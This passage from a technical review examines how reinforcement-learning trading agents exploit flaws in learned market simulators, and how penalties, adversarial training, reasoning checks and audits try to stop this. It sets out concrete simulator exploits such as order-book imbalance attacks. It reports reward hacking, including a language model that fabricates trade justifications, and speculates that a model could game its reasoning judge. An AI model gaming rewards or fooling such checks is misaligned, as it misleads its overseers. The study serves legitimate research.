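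A perfect predictor would produce only allowed surfaces. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all possible next surfaces, and because the limits are linear, an average of allowed surfaces is also allowed. The violations therefore come from imperfect fitting. Zhang measures them with a penalty equal to half the squared distance from the set of allowed surfaces. The average penalty was between 0.001 and 0.01 for the network's predictions and zero for the generator.

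To separate false profit from the rest, Zhang values each trade twice, once on the predicted surface $\hat w$ and once on the nearest allowed surface $\Pi(\hat w)$. Moving a surface to the nearest allowed one is called projection. If $r(w,a)$ is the profit from action $a$ on surface $w$, then

$$r(\hat w,a) = \underbrace{r(\Pi(\hat w),a)}_{\text{allowed}} + \underbrace{r(\hat w,a)-r(\Pi(\hat w),a)}_{\text{ghost arbitrage}}.$$

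If the network prices the three calls at \$14, \$10 and \$5, the combination costs 14 − 20 + 5 = −\$1, so the agent receives \$1 for taking it. The nearest prices that meet the butterfly condition are about \$14.17, \$9.67 and \$5.17, at which the combination costs nothing. The whole dollar is ghost arbitrage. (This example projects the prices directly, while Zhang projects total variances.)

The split misses any false profit that arises inside the allowed set. If the network makes option prices drift upwards but keeps every surface within the allowed set, the agent's gain from the drift counts as legitimate. The reweighting method of Buehler and colleagues targets this kind of drift.

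### An incentive that depends on the baseline

Zhang's main theorem says that an agent trained for profit alone has an incentive to seek ghost arbitrage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total profit of policy $\pi$, made up of an allowed part $J_A(\pi)$ and a ghost part $J_G(\pi)$. Let $b$ be a simple baseline strategy, and assume that no policy's allowed profit exceeds that of $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof then takes two lines:

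$$J(\pi) = J_A(\pi) + J_G(\pi) \le J_A(b) + \varepsilon + J_G(\pi),$$
$$\text{so}\quad J_G(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - J_A(b) - \varepsilon.$$

If the agent earns more than $J_A(b)+\varepsilon$, its ghost profit must be positive.

The theorem's usefulness depends largely on the assumption that the baseline is near-optimal. Suppose the baseline earns an allowed profit of 2, while the best legitimate hedge would earn 5. An agent that earns 4 may have learned a good hedge. The assumption then holds only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 3, which gives a lower bound of −1 on ghost profit, too weak to show whether there is any. Zhang's baselines are a strategy that never trades and one that follows trends in volatility. Zhang calls their near-optimality a design choice and does not test it.

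### Agents that earned less than doing nothing

Zhang trained the agents with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One agent maximised profit alone. Four others maximised profit minus the penalty multiplied by a weight of 5, 10, 20 or 40. For a "selection-only" agent, Zhang trained on profit but used the penalty to choose among saved versions of the policy. The results in the unshocked market were as follows:

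| Strategy | Mean profit per step | Mean of worst 5% of steps | Mean penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Profit only | −0.0022 | −0.0261 | 0.00699 |
| Weight 5 | −0.0202 | −0.0429 | 0.00647 |
| Weight 10 | −0.0175 | −0.0387 | 0.00371 |
| Weight 20 | −0.0204 | −0.0454 | 0.00396 |
| Weight 40 | −0.0092 | −0.0134 | 0.00474 |
| Selection-only | −0.0223 | −0.0489 | 0.00792 |
| Never trade | 0.0191 | 0.0139 | 0.00550 |
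| Trade at random | 0.0099 | −0.0161 | 0.00551 |
| Follow volatility trends | 0.0146 | 0.0033 | 0.00534 |

The results do not establish Zhang's conclusion that the trained agents systematically exploit ghost arbitrage and that penalties do not fix this. The split defines ghost profit precisely enough to compute, but the results do not include it for any agent. Every agent also lost money on average in the flawed simulator, while the strategy that never trades made money, so the agents had no advantage over that baseline for a paired test to remove. They may have collected ghost profit and lost more elsewhere, but only calculating the ghost profit could show that.

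The more obvious explanation is that training failed. The agents with weights of 0, 5, 10 and 20 all scored worse on their own training rewards than they would have by never trading. The agent with a weight of 40 scored slightly better than never trading, at −0.199 per step against −0.201. But the weight-10 agent's policy would have scored −0.166 on the weight-40 agent's reward, so the weight-40 agent was also far from its optimum.

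A second theorem points the same way. Zhang calls the trade-off between profit and violations the law-strength frontier, and proves that a higher penalty weight can only lower both or leave them unchanged. Let the best policy at weight $\lambda_1$ have profit $P_1$ and penalty $L_1$, and the best policy at a higher weight $\lambda_2$ have $P_2$ and $L_2$. Since each is at least as good as the other on its own reward,

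$$P_1-\lambda_1L_1 \ge P_2-\lambda_1L_2, \qquad P_2-\lambda_2L_2 \ge P_1-\lambda_2L_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(L_1-L_2)\ge 0$, so $L_1\ge L_2$, and the first inequality then gives $P_1\ge P_2$. In the experiment, raising the weight from 5 to 10 lowered the penalty but raised the profit, and raising it from 20 to 40 raised both. Neither result is possible with optimal policies, so the table does not trace the theoretical frontier.

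The penalty may still have had some effect. The weight-10 agent's mean penalty was 47% below the profit-only agent's and also below that of every baseline, which contradicts Zhang's claim that the baselines dominate all the trained agents. But in Zhang's main comparison, a different penalised run had a mean penalty of 0.00786, higher than the profit-only agent's. Each setting had only one random seed, so the results cannot separate an effect of the penalty from luck in training.

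It is also unclear how an agent could reduce the penalty. Zhang first defines the network as predicting the next surface from past surfaces, without the agent's action as an input. Every policy would then face the same sequence of surfaces and the same penalty, which could add noise to training but could not reward better behaviour. Zhang later adds the action to the inputs but doesn't explain how a trade moves the surface. Never trading and trading at random led to almost identical penalties, as one would expect if actions had no effect. The trained agents' penalties varied much more, but differences between test episodes could account for some of that.

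The strategy that never trades earns 0.0191 a step because it starts with a position, such as an option it has sold, and keeps it. This profit is suspiciously steady. Its average is 2.99 times its standard deviation, which would be an annual Sharpe ratio of about 47 if each step were a day, and even the worst 5% of steps made money. Real option sellers sometimes lose heavily, so the baseline, which is supposed to be free of artifacts, may itself be profiting from one.

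Zhang also tested the strategies in a shocked market, with long-term variance four times as high and the short-term component doubled. To compare how badly they cope, Zhang uses a "graceful failure index", defined as the rise in the mean penalty per unit of shock. The mean penalty rose by about 0.0002 for both the profit-only agent and never trading, but the published index is between 1.3 and 2.0 for the agent and zero for never trading. The penalty rose most, by 0.0011, for the volatility trend follower, whose published index is at most 0.38. These values don't fit the definition, so they cannot support Zhang's claim that the simple strategies fail more gracefully.

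According to a final "no-free-lunch" theorem, an agent can beat the baselines on profit only by doing worse on the penalty or the index. The proof sketch assumes that ghost profit is at least a multiple of the penalty minus a constant, but then treats this lower bound as an upper bound. The stated assumption means that a large penalty implies ghost profit, but not the converse. A more modest result in the study does hold: for a given position, ghost profit cannot exceed a constant times the distance from the allowed set.

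### Why a soft penalty leaves some exploitation in place

That bound grows linearly with the distance, whereas Zhang's penalty grows with the square of the distance. This difference alone lets some reward hacking past a soft penalty, even when training works perfectly.

Let $d$ be the distance from the allowed set, and suppose the agent's actions control it. If ghost profit equals $d$ and the penalty weight is 10, the agent maximises

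$$d - 5d^2.$$

The agent's net reward at distance $d$ outside the allowed set has slope $1-10d$, so the best distance is 0.1 rather than 0. There the agent gains 0.1 in ghost profit and loses 0.05 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.05. A small step outside the allowed set always increases the net reward, because the ghost profit grows in proportion to the distance while the penalty grows with its square.

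If the agent gains $gd$ from moving a distance $d$ and pays a penalty of $\lambda d^2/2$, its best distance is $g/\lambda$. With $g = 1$, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 40 cuts this distance from 0.1 to 0.025, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. An agent that quadruples its position may also quadruple $g$, which brings the best distance back to 0.1. A penalty of $cd$, proportional to the distance, removes the incentive if $c$ exceeds $g$. To choose $c$, the designer needs an upper limit on $g$, for example from a cap on positions.

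If the violations occur regardless of what the agent does, penalizing them does not help at any weight, because the agent receives the same penalty under every policy and still gains from positions that exploit the errors.

Hard projection handles both cases by replacing each predicted surface with the nearest allowed one before the simulator calculates any profit, so ghost arbitrage is zero by definition. The simulator should also feed the projected surface back into the network, or later predictions will start from a forbidden one. Zhang recommends projection but did not test it. A designer could also build the network to output only allowed prices, much as Buehler and colleagues did for their option simulator.

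Projected prices can still be wrong. Suppose the true prices of the three calls are \$14, \$9.50 and \$5, and the network gets only the middle one wrong, at \$10. Projection gives \$14.17, \$9.67 and \$5.17. The overall error has shrunk, as it must when the true prices are in a convex allowed set, but the outer calls are now 17 cents too expensive. An agent could make a false profit by selling them, though less than the 50 cents it could have made on the middle call before projection.

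### Attacks on a generated order book

Researchers can test an order book simulator by attacking it with trading strategies and judging whether the profits are plausible. They rely on judgment because order books have no equivalent of the butterfly condition, which identifies impossible profits in option prices. In 2023, Coletta and colleagues tested a generative adversarial network from 2022 this way. The network receives a summary of the book and of recent trades, then generates the next order. Its inputs include the spread, the volume in the book, and the share of that volume made up of bids, called the book imbalance in their paper.

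The model had passed the usual realism checks when running alone. Its response to market orders also looked realistic. The price rose during a series of purchases and afterwards kept about two thirds of the rise, which agrees with an earlier measurement in real markets. But limit orders moved the price more than market orders, which the researchers had not expected. They traced this partly to the imbalance input. When they fixed it at a high value, prices drifted upwards.

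They then designed three strategies, all of them round trips, so that the final profit is cash:

- **A naive market maker** posts equal bids and asks at a fixed distance from the best prices and updates them every five seconds. It made consistent profits at a range of distances. It lost its advantage when it posted at the best prices themselves, because it built up large holdings that were expensive to close.
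- **An attack on the imbalance** keeps a bid for 200 shares one tick below the best bid, and offers 20 shares one tick above the best ask. If each side of the book otherwise holds 100 shares, this raises the share of bids from 50% to 71%. The network responds with orders that push up the price while the agent accumulates shares. After ten minutes, the agent sells everything with a market order and still makes a profit.
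- **An attack on order placement** uses the fact that the network sets prices relative to the current best one. Suppose the tick is \$1 and the best ask is \$101. An order that the network places one tick above the best ask goes in at \$102. If the agent first offers a small amount at \$99, the same order goes in at \$100. The agent can thus pull down the price of every new sell order and profit from a larger short position.

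The agent lost money when it pushed up the price with market orders, because selling its large holdings cost it more than it gained from the rise. A designer who tested price impact only with market orders, as is usual, would therefore have missed the weakness.

Coletta and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent that saw only its holdings and the spread. The agent learned to mix naive market making with the imbalance attack. When it held many shares, it posted a large bid near the best price and a sell order further away, which pushed up the value of its holdings. When it had a large short position, it posted a large sell order to push the price down.

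This is some of the most direct evidence that a learning agent exploits a learned simulator, because the researchers had already found the weaknesses that the agent learned to use. But it is not a full paired test. The argument that the profits are false rests mainly on how easily simple strategies earned them. Market makers also profit in real markets, and large limit orders move real prices, so some of the profit might survive in a better simulator.

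The researchers proposed three improved models. One gave its network more information, including the imbalance over ten price levels, price changes over one and five minutes, and the amount recently traded. Without a trading strategy running in it, this model looked about as realistic as the original, with slightly better price paths. The naive market maker and the imbalance attack became less profitable but still worked. Running the same strategies in both versions resembles a paired test, although retraining the network may have changed much besides the targeted weakness. None of the three models addressed the placement rule or the lack of trading agents in the network's training. The researchers outlined future repairs for both, including a training loop that checks the simulator against trading strategies.

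### A market of imitators

A learned simulator can imitate whole trading styles instead of generating individual orders. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI 2026), Zhang and Yu built one from minute-by-minute prices of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. They divided the data from 2019 to 2024 at major highs and lows and labelled the minutes in each period with the trades that someone who knew what would happen next would have made. They then trained ten networks, each on a different period, to copy those trades using the information available at the time. Another network weighs the ten imitators' actions and turns them into a price change. The final trading agent trades alongside the imitators, so its orders can influence the price.

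The imitators are supposed to supply diversity, but their results differed little. On new data, each started with \$1 million and ended within \$90 of it, and one never traded. The network that sets the price learned only from the imitators, with no outside trader in the market. Its published design has one input for each imitator, with no explanation of how the network accounts for an extra participant. The design does not force the price to rise when the agent buys, or rule out the profitable round trips that Huberman and Stanzl describe.

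Zhang and Yu tested the trained agent on 12 unseen stretches of historical data. It returned 1.98% on average, compared with 0.96% for buying and holding the fund. Its largest drawdown averaged 4.97%, compared with 9.11%. It gained less in rising markets (12.2% against 18.6%) and lost less in falling ones (6.6% against 14.2%). Keeping half the money in cash would also have roughly halved the losses, so much of the protection may come from holding less of the fund. A similar agent trained on the historical data behaved almost exactly like buying and holding.

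Because these tests took place outside the simulator in which the agent learned, success in them is evidence that it learned more than artifacts. But historical replay cannot show whether the agent had learned realistic price impact. Zhang and Yu credit the simulated impact for the agent's caution, yet they do not report a comparison with the same simulator with that impact switched off. They also do not report the agent's profit in its training simulator, so readers cannot measure how much its profit fell outside it. They did not search for exploitable responses or compare the simulated price impact with real measurements. An easy first step would be to run fixed round trips of different sizes and speeds through the simulator and check whether any of them makes money on average.

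### Training a simulator against a critic

The newest order-book simulators generate orders much as a language model generates words. Each order becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* measured this in a model with 78.5 million parameters trained on Google shares. By one measure, the gap between real and generated orders grew to 3.1 times its initial size over a run of 500 orders and other messages.

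To reduce the gap, the researchers trained a second network, the critic, to tell real sequences from generated ones. They made small random changes to the generator, scored the resulting sequences with the critic, and adjusted the generator towards the changes whose sequences scored as most realistic. In tests on data from January and February 2026, the average error on a set of market statistics fell by 17.6%. Continuing the original training with the same computing budget produced no improvement. The factor by which errors accumulated also fell, from 3.1 to 2.3.

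Realism improved for the first 15 to 20 training steps and then declined, as the generator kept raising its score from the critic in ways that did not make the market more realistic. By step 50, the model in one of three trial runs was 25.4% less realistic than the original. This is a measured case of reward hacking, with the critic's score as the proxy reward and realism as the true objective, though it occurred in the simulator rather than in a trading agent. In the final experiments, the researchers stopped training after 30 steps and chose the best saved version using market statistics that did not depend on the critic.

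An earlier critic reused the generator's internal representation of the market, and with that critic, higher reward tended to go with less realism. A critic that learned directly from the messages gave more consistent results.

However, the error in the spread grew by 34%, even as the average across all statistics improved. The critic receives the stream of messages but not the resulting order book, so it can reward orders that are realistic individually but together produce the wrong gap between bids and asks. If that gap is too wide, an agent that posts limit orders may earn too much on each trade, while one that uses market orders pays too much.

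All of these tests measure the simulator's realism with no outside agent trading in it, and the researchers leave realistic market impact to future work. A more realistic stream of orders might be harder to exploit, but Coletta and colleagues' model shows that a simulator can look realistic when run on its own and still let simple attacks make a profit.

The same training method could replace the critic with a trading agent, or use both, and reward the generator for preventing the agent from making false profits. Specifying which profits are false is difficult. If the generator earns reward whenever the agent loses money, it can widen the spread until nobody can trade profitably. Coletta and colleagues would prefer a simulator that is too hard over one that is too easy, but an agent trained in a market with excessive spreads would learn to turn down trades worth making.

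## Experiments with training methods that make exploitation harder

A designer who can't repair every flaw in a simulator can instead change how the agent learns. Zhang's penalty for impossible option prices was one attempt at this, but it only covers a flaw the designer can describe in advance. Other methods require less knowledge of the flaw. The best-studied one trains the agent in many different simulated markets, so that a profit available in only one of them adds little to its reward.

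### Averages and worst cases

The simplest version draws new market settings at random for each episode, a method that researchers call domain randomisation. Chionas, Kleitsikas and colleagues (2026), in *SAiFE-gym*, use it for agents that supply the funds in the pools of decentralised exchanges. If $M$ is the set of simulators and $J_m(\pi)$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in simulator $m$, the agent maximises the average of $J_m(\pi)$ over $M$. Robust training maximises the worst case instead:

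$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in M}\;J_m(\pi).$$

A second learning program, the adversary, often searches for the worst case by choosing the market settings. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so if the agent finds a profit that depends on one setting, the adversary gets more reward by changing that setting, and the agent's reward for the behaviour disappears. The two usually train together, each adapting to the other.

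Suppose three simulators differ only in drift. During an episode, the price rises by 30 ticks in simulator A, stays level in B and falls by 10 ticks in C. One policy buys and holds one share. The other posts bids and asks, keeps its holdings near zero, and gets ten fills per episode, each half a tick better than the mid price. In the real market, the price has no drift but moves an average of 0.7 ticks against the agent after each fill. All three simulators omit this adverse move.

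| Profit in ticks | A | B | C | Average | Worst case | Real market |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Buy and hold | 30 | 0 | −10 | 6.7 | −10 | 0 |
| Post bids and asks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −2 |

An agent trained in A alone learns to buy and hold, and so does one trained on the average of the three simulators. An adversary would respond to that policy by choosing C, so worst-case training favours posting bids and asks instead. This removes the false profit from drift. But the profit from posting bids and asks is also false, and the adversary can't remove it because no simulator in the set includes adverse moves. The policy that is best in the worst case therefore loses money in the real market.

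Varying the simulator's rules as well as its numerical settings would make exploitation harder. The simulators of Chionas and colleagues have interchangeable parts, including two rules for price impact. One moves the price by a single step for every trade, while the other moves it by an amount that depends on the trade's size and the funds in the pool. An agent trained under both rules could not rely on a profit that exists under only one, but it could still exploit a flaw common to both.

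### A market maker against an adversary

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the approach on a standard mathematical model of market making. The agent posts a bid and an ask for one unit each, at a distance $\delta$ from the current price. Each order fills at a rate of

$$\lambda = A\,e^{-k\delta},$$

so orders further from the price trade less often. An episode lasts one unit of time, divided into 200 steps.

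They trained agents in three kinds of market. The fixed market had no drift, with $A = 140$ and $k = 1.5$. The random market drew the drift from between −5 and 5, $A$ from between 105 and 175, and $k$ from between 1.125 and 1.875 at the start of each episode. In the third market, an adversary chose all three within the same limits at every step, and it could see the agent's holdings. Training lasted a million episodes. They then tested every agent in the fixed market for 100,000 episodes:

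| Training market | Mean profit | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final holdings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
| Adversary | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Fixed, with a penalty on holdings | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |

The Sharpe ratio here is the mean profit per episode divided by its standard deviation, so it isn't comparable with the annual ratios in earlier sections.

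The adversary improved the ratio mainly by making large holdings lose money. Holdings of $H$ earn $bH$ per unit of time when the drift is $b$. The adversary learned to choose a drift of −5 whenever the agent held a positive amount and +5 whenever it held a negative one, so 20 units held for a whole episode would lose 100. Random drift helps such a position as often as it hurts, which explains why random training hardly reduced the agent's holdings. An adversary that controlled only $A$ or only $k$ did not help either. It made trades as rare as possible, whatever the agent did.

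As the last row shows, an ordinary penalty on holdings achieved most of the improvement without an adversary. The advantage of using an adversary is that it avoids having to choose the size of the penalty, but it still requires choosing a limit on the drift.

The experiment tests agents' sensitivity to uncertain settings more than their exploitation of the simulator. The fixed market has no drift to exploit, so the agent trained there took unrewarded risk rather than collecting false profit. Spooner and Savani also tested agents in random markets, where the variance of profits rose by an average of 98.1% for agents trained in the fixed market and 86.0% for those trained in random ones.

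The fill model is a more serious flaw, and all three training markets share it. Fills arrive independently of where the price goes next, the assumption that DeLise found so misleading. A rough calculation for the fixed market shows that nearly all the profit comes from these fills, with no adverse price move to offset it. The most profitable distance is $1/k$, or about 0.67, at which each side gets about 51.5 fills per episode. The two sides together therefore earn about 69, close to the reported 67. The adversary can push the price against the agent after a fill, but by at most 0.025 per step, while each fill earns about 0.7.

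In *Robust Market Making*, a later replication, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) let the agent withdraw one or both of its orders. This raised its returns, its Sharpe ratio or both, and some of the trained agents still quoted 99.9% of the time. However, the agent learned against only one adversary, which they had trained first and then kept fixed. They also kept the same fill formula. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes another variant, from 2021, in which the adversary moves the agent's quotes instead of changing the market.

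### Imagining market impact during replay

Robust training can also target a known artifact. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, apply it to the missing market impact in historical replay. They don't build a reactive market. Instead, they let the probabilities of the next state differ from the recorded ones $P_0$ by a shift $u$, and train the agent on the worst shift in an allowed set $U_{s,a}$:

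$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)V(s')+\min_{u\in U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}u(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state.

Suppose an agent has bought some shares and has more to buy. In the recorded data, the next price is \$100 with 80% probability and \$101 with 20% probability, an average of \$100.20. If the set allows a shift of 30 percentage points towards the higher price, the agent plans for an average of \$100.50. It therefore learns that buying now makes its later purchases more expensive, although the replay never showed this.

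Earlier methods used symmetric sets, which allow equally large shifts in both directions. An agent that buys shares to hold would then prepare for its own purchase to lower the price. That effect is implausible, and preparing for it may stop the agent from making worthwhile trades. Ma and Huang use sets shaped like ellipses, which can allow larger shifts in the direction of the trade. They derive formulas for the worst shift, so the agent needs no separate search or adversary to find it.

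Ma and Huang report higher Sharpe ratios than existing reinforcement learning methods achieved, and say the advantage persisted as trading volume grew. Their tests add simulated impact to real market data, so the results depend on how realistic that impact is. The size of the set of possible impacts is also a matter of judgment. If the set is too small, it may not include the true impact. If it is too large, the agent becomes too cautious, and they acknowledge that their method can't rule this out.

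### An adversary that controls economic conditions

*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines an adversary with a learned simulator. The simulator, a generative adversarial network, produces daily market data from past prices, random noise and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. The adversary alters the indicators, within a limit, to create market conditions in which the trading agent does badly.

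The agent can't see these alterations. It keeps an estimate of the market's hidden state, called a belief, and uses Bayesian updating to revise it from the prices it observes. Both sides train against an average of the other's past policies, because training only against the latest one can make them cycle through the same policies.

The agent can buy, sell short or close its position once a day. Xia and colleagues trained and tested it separately on nine exchange-traded funds for commodities, currencies and share indices. They used 2018 to 2020 for validation and 2021 to 2024 for testing, with earlier data for training. A simple average of the published annual returns across the nine funds gives:

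| Method | Average annual return (%) |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 16.5 |
| Random noise instead of the adversary | 12.0 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning (DQN) | 9.7 |
| Adversary that alters the agent's inputs, without the generator | 8.9 |
| Buy and hold | −0.2 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because it keeps the generator and removes only the adversary. The full method had a higher return, a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller maximum loss than this version on all nine funds. The comparison for the currency fund FXB is doubtful because its random-noise figures are identical to those of an unrelated method and may be a copying error. The agent trained without the generator did worse on average than ordinary reinforcement learning. Xia and colleagues call its policy overly conservative, which suggests that an adversary helps only if it creates plausible markets.

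Because these held-out tests use real prices, they provide evidence that the adversary helped the agent cope with new market conditions. They don't show that it prevented artifact exploitation, because the study does not measure how much of the agents' simulated profit was false. The generator also receives no information about the agent's trades, so none of the markets it creates can include the agent's market impact. The historical test omits market impact too. This omission may hardly matter for a small account that trades once a day, but the adversary would give a large account no protection against it.

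### Checking the reasoning behind a trade

A trading reward can mislead even if every price behind it is correct, because a bad decision may make money by luck. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) address this problem of noisy returns, rather than simulator faults, in *Trade-R1*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to choose Chinese shares from daily news and market summaries. The market reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and trading costs.

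The training data covered July 2024 to June 2025, which contains only about 24 separate ten-day windows. With so little data, a model can raise its reward by remembering which shares did well, without learning to analyse the news.

To discourage this, Sun and colleagues check the model's written reasoning. A search program first retrieves the passages most relevant to each chosen share, which cuts the text to check from about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) to 10,000. A second language model then scores whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision agrees with the evidence. The average of these three scores, $s$, lies between 0 and 1.

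One version of the training adds a fixed bonus to the market reward $r$, making the total $r+2s$. The other scales the market reward:

$$G(r,s)=\begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0,\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A higher reasoning score raises the reward for both gains and losses. A 4% gain counts as 6% with a perfect score and 2% with a score of zero. A 4% loss counts as 4% with a perfect score and 8% with a score of zero.

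All versions were tested on July to October 2025, in China and also in the United States, where none had trained. The figures average five training runs:

| Training | Return, China (%) | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.6 | 0.897 | 0.019 | 16.9 |
| Market reward only | 37.6 | 0.437 | 0.225 | 12.6 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4 | 0.956 | 0.004 | 11.4 |
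| Scaled reward | 37.8 | 0.974 | 0.001 | 15.3 |

Without the check, training raised the return in China but halved the reasoning score, and the model invented far more of its supporting claims. Sun and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the model memorises past winners and makes up justifications. The reasoning clearly got worse, but they did not separately test whether memorising was the cause.

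Both versions of the check restored the reasoning score in China without reducing returns. The benefit was smaller in the United States, where the scaled reward led to a reasoning score of 0.777 and a hallucination rate of 0.080, compared with 0.774 and 0.069 for the untrained model. The untrained model also earned more there than any trained version. The test period has only about eight separate ten-day windows, so even seemingly large differences in returns could be due to chance.

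The scaled reward reduces the influence of lucky trades only when some of the answers being compared have better reasoning scores than others, which weakens the theoretical argument for it. Sun and colleagues argue that it works because it halves the reward when $s$ is zero. But their training algorithm compares eight answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, so the halving cancels out if all eight make money with a reasoning score of zero.

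The model can also game the check. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues multiplied the return by the score. This rewards bad reasoning on losing trades, since a 4% loss counts as only 0.8% if the score is 0.2. The average score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, which they interpret as the model evading the penalty. However, the model writes its reasoning before the outcome is known, so it could deliberately lower its score on losing trades only if it expected a loss. The gap may also arise because poorly supported choices lose money more often. With the scaled reward, the score on losing trades was 0.966.

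A more capable model might learn to write explanations that satisfy the judge but do not influence its choices. The reported reasoning scores would not reveal this, because training rewards the same scores. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point and left open whether longer training would lead the model to bypass the check.

The check also doesn't detect look-ahead. If tomorrow's news appears in today's summary by mistake, the model can quote it accurately, draw a sensible conclusion and get a high score for a trade based on news that wasn't available at the time.

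### Auditing the reward

A designer can also check whether the agent's decisions match the investor's stated goal. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) studies investors who want to maximize expected final wealth minus a penalty for its variance. Designers often approximate this goal by rewarding each step's gain and penalizing each step's variance, but this can lead to different decisions from those the original goal would produce.

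Suppose a share gains or loses \$1 today with equal probability. The agent expects to earn 50 cents more than usual later if the share falls, and 50 cents less if it rises. Its final wealth varies by 50 cents in either direction whether it holds no shares or one, though holding one reverses the signs. Buying the share therefore adds no risk to final wealth, but a step-by-step reward penalises the agent for today's full \$1 swing. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will hold too few shares.

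The audit measures how much the investor's objective would improve if the agent changed its action at one point and kept its later policy the same. Tavakoli and colleagues call this the one-step deviation gain, $\mathcal{E}$, and prove a limit on it:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert g\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}}{2\sqrt{\varphi}\,H}+\frac{\sqrt{\varphi}}{2}\,S.$$

The first term measures how much the agent could still improve its action according to its own estimate of future gains. Here $g$ is the slope of the estimated objective, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of returns, $\varphi$ is the penalty on variance, and $H$ is the growth of money until the end. The second term covers mistakes in the estimate of future gains, and $S$ is an upper bound on how much those mistakes differ between market states. A mistake that is the same in every state changes no decision, so it adds nothing to this term.

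Tavakoli and colleagues tested a corrected reward in nine small artificial markets where the correct policy was known, using twenty random seeds. The corrected reward accounts for the link between today's return and later gains. The distance from the correct policy was 59.2% smaller for the agent trained on this reward than for a matching neural network trained on the step-by-step reward. The most the agent could gain by deviating from its own policy for one step was also 81.4% smaller. In a separate comparison using PPO, the reductions were 33.3% and 49.8%.

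The audit needs a lot of data. One policy had a true deviation gain of about 0.0005, but after 786,432 fresh observations the lowest upper limit the audit could guarantee was 0.0050. An investor willing to tolerate a gain of 0.001 would get no clear answer, even though the policy was within that tolerance.

Historical tests covered 432 months of US industry returns from 1990 to 2025. They used a simpler, single-period objective and did not involve the trained agents. Correcting the reward made the portfolios match the intended objective almost exactly, but did not improve realised investment performance. With ten industries, the Sharpe ratio was 0.570 with the corrected reward and 0.573 with an uncorrected one. A portfolio that minimised variance and ignored expected returns reached 0.645. A reward that correctly represents the investor's preferences can still lead to poor choices if the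 estimates of future returns are poor.

For the same reason, an audit of the reward can't detect a false market. The section on theory described a simulator with a spurious drift of 0.03% a day. In that simulated market, the correct decision is to hold $3/g$ units, so an agent that does this has no deviation gain and passes the audit. An agent that refuses to bet on the drift has a deviation gain of $0.00045/g$ a day, which is the false profit it turned down minus the penalty for risk. Logs of reward components have the same limitation. The audit by Tavakoli and colleagues also assumes that the agent's trades do not move prices, so it does not cover market impact.

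### General defences against reward hacking

Some defences from other areas of reinforcement learning were not tested on trading in the studies that introduced them. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) propose that an agent should reject new experience if learning from it would make its behaviour worse by its current standards. They tested this in four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking. A trading simulator with a faulty fill model could not supply such data, because almost every trade would contain the error.

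*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tests detectors in 15 environments, none of them a financial market. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward. To use these two against a simulator artifact, a designer would need a simulated market without the artifact to measure the true reward, and could then train the agent in that market instead.

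## Tests after training: held-out data, corrections for search, and live trading

Whichever training method a designer uses, the finished policy still needs tests that can tell real profit from false. The common tests detect different failures:

| Test | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out dates in the same simulator | A policy fitted to noise in the training dates | An artifact present in both periods |
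| Correction for the number of strategies tried | A winner that was merely lucky | An artifact, which makes the winner look better |
| Second, independently built simulator | A flaw that only one simulator has | A flaw that both have |
| Paper trading (simulated orders at current market prices) | Look-ahead, because the future has not happened yet | Errors in the fill model and costs |
| Live trading with real money | Any artifact large enough to stand out from market noise | Small false profits, and the cause of a loss |

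### Unseen dates and second simulators

A language model may have read about the held-out dates during training. Jackson Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. A small network trained from scratch has no such memory, but its designer may still choose assets or risk limits that suit a crash they remember.

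A second simulator is most informative when different people built it on different assumptions. If both simulators fill orders at the mid price, both will show the same false profit. Even when their results differ, the designer still needs a paired test to find the flaw.

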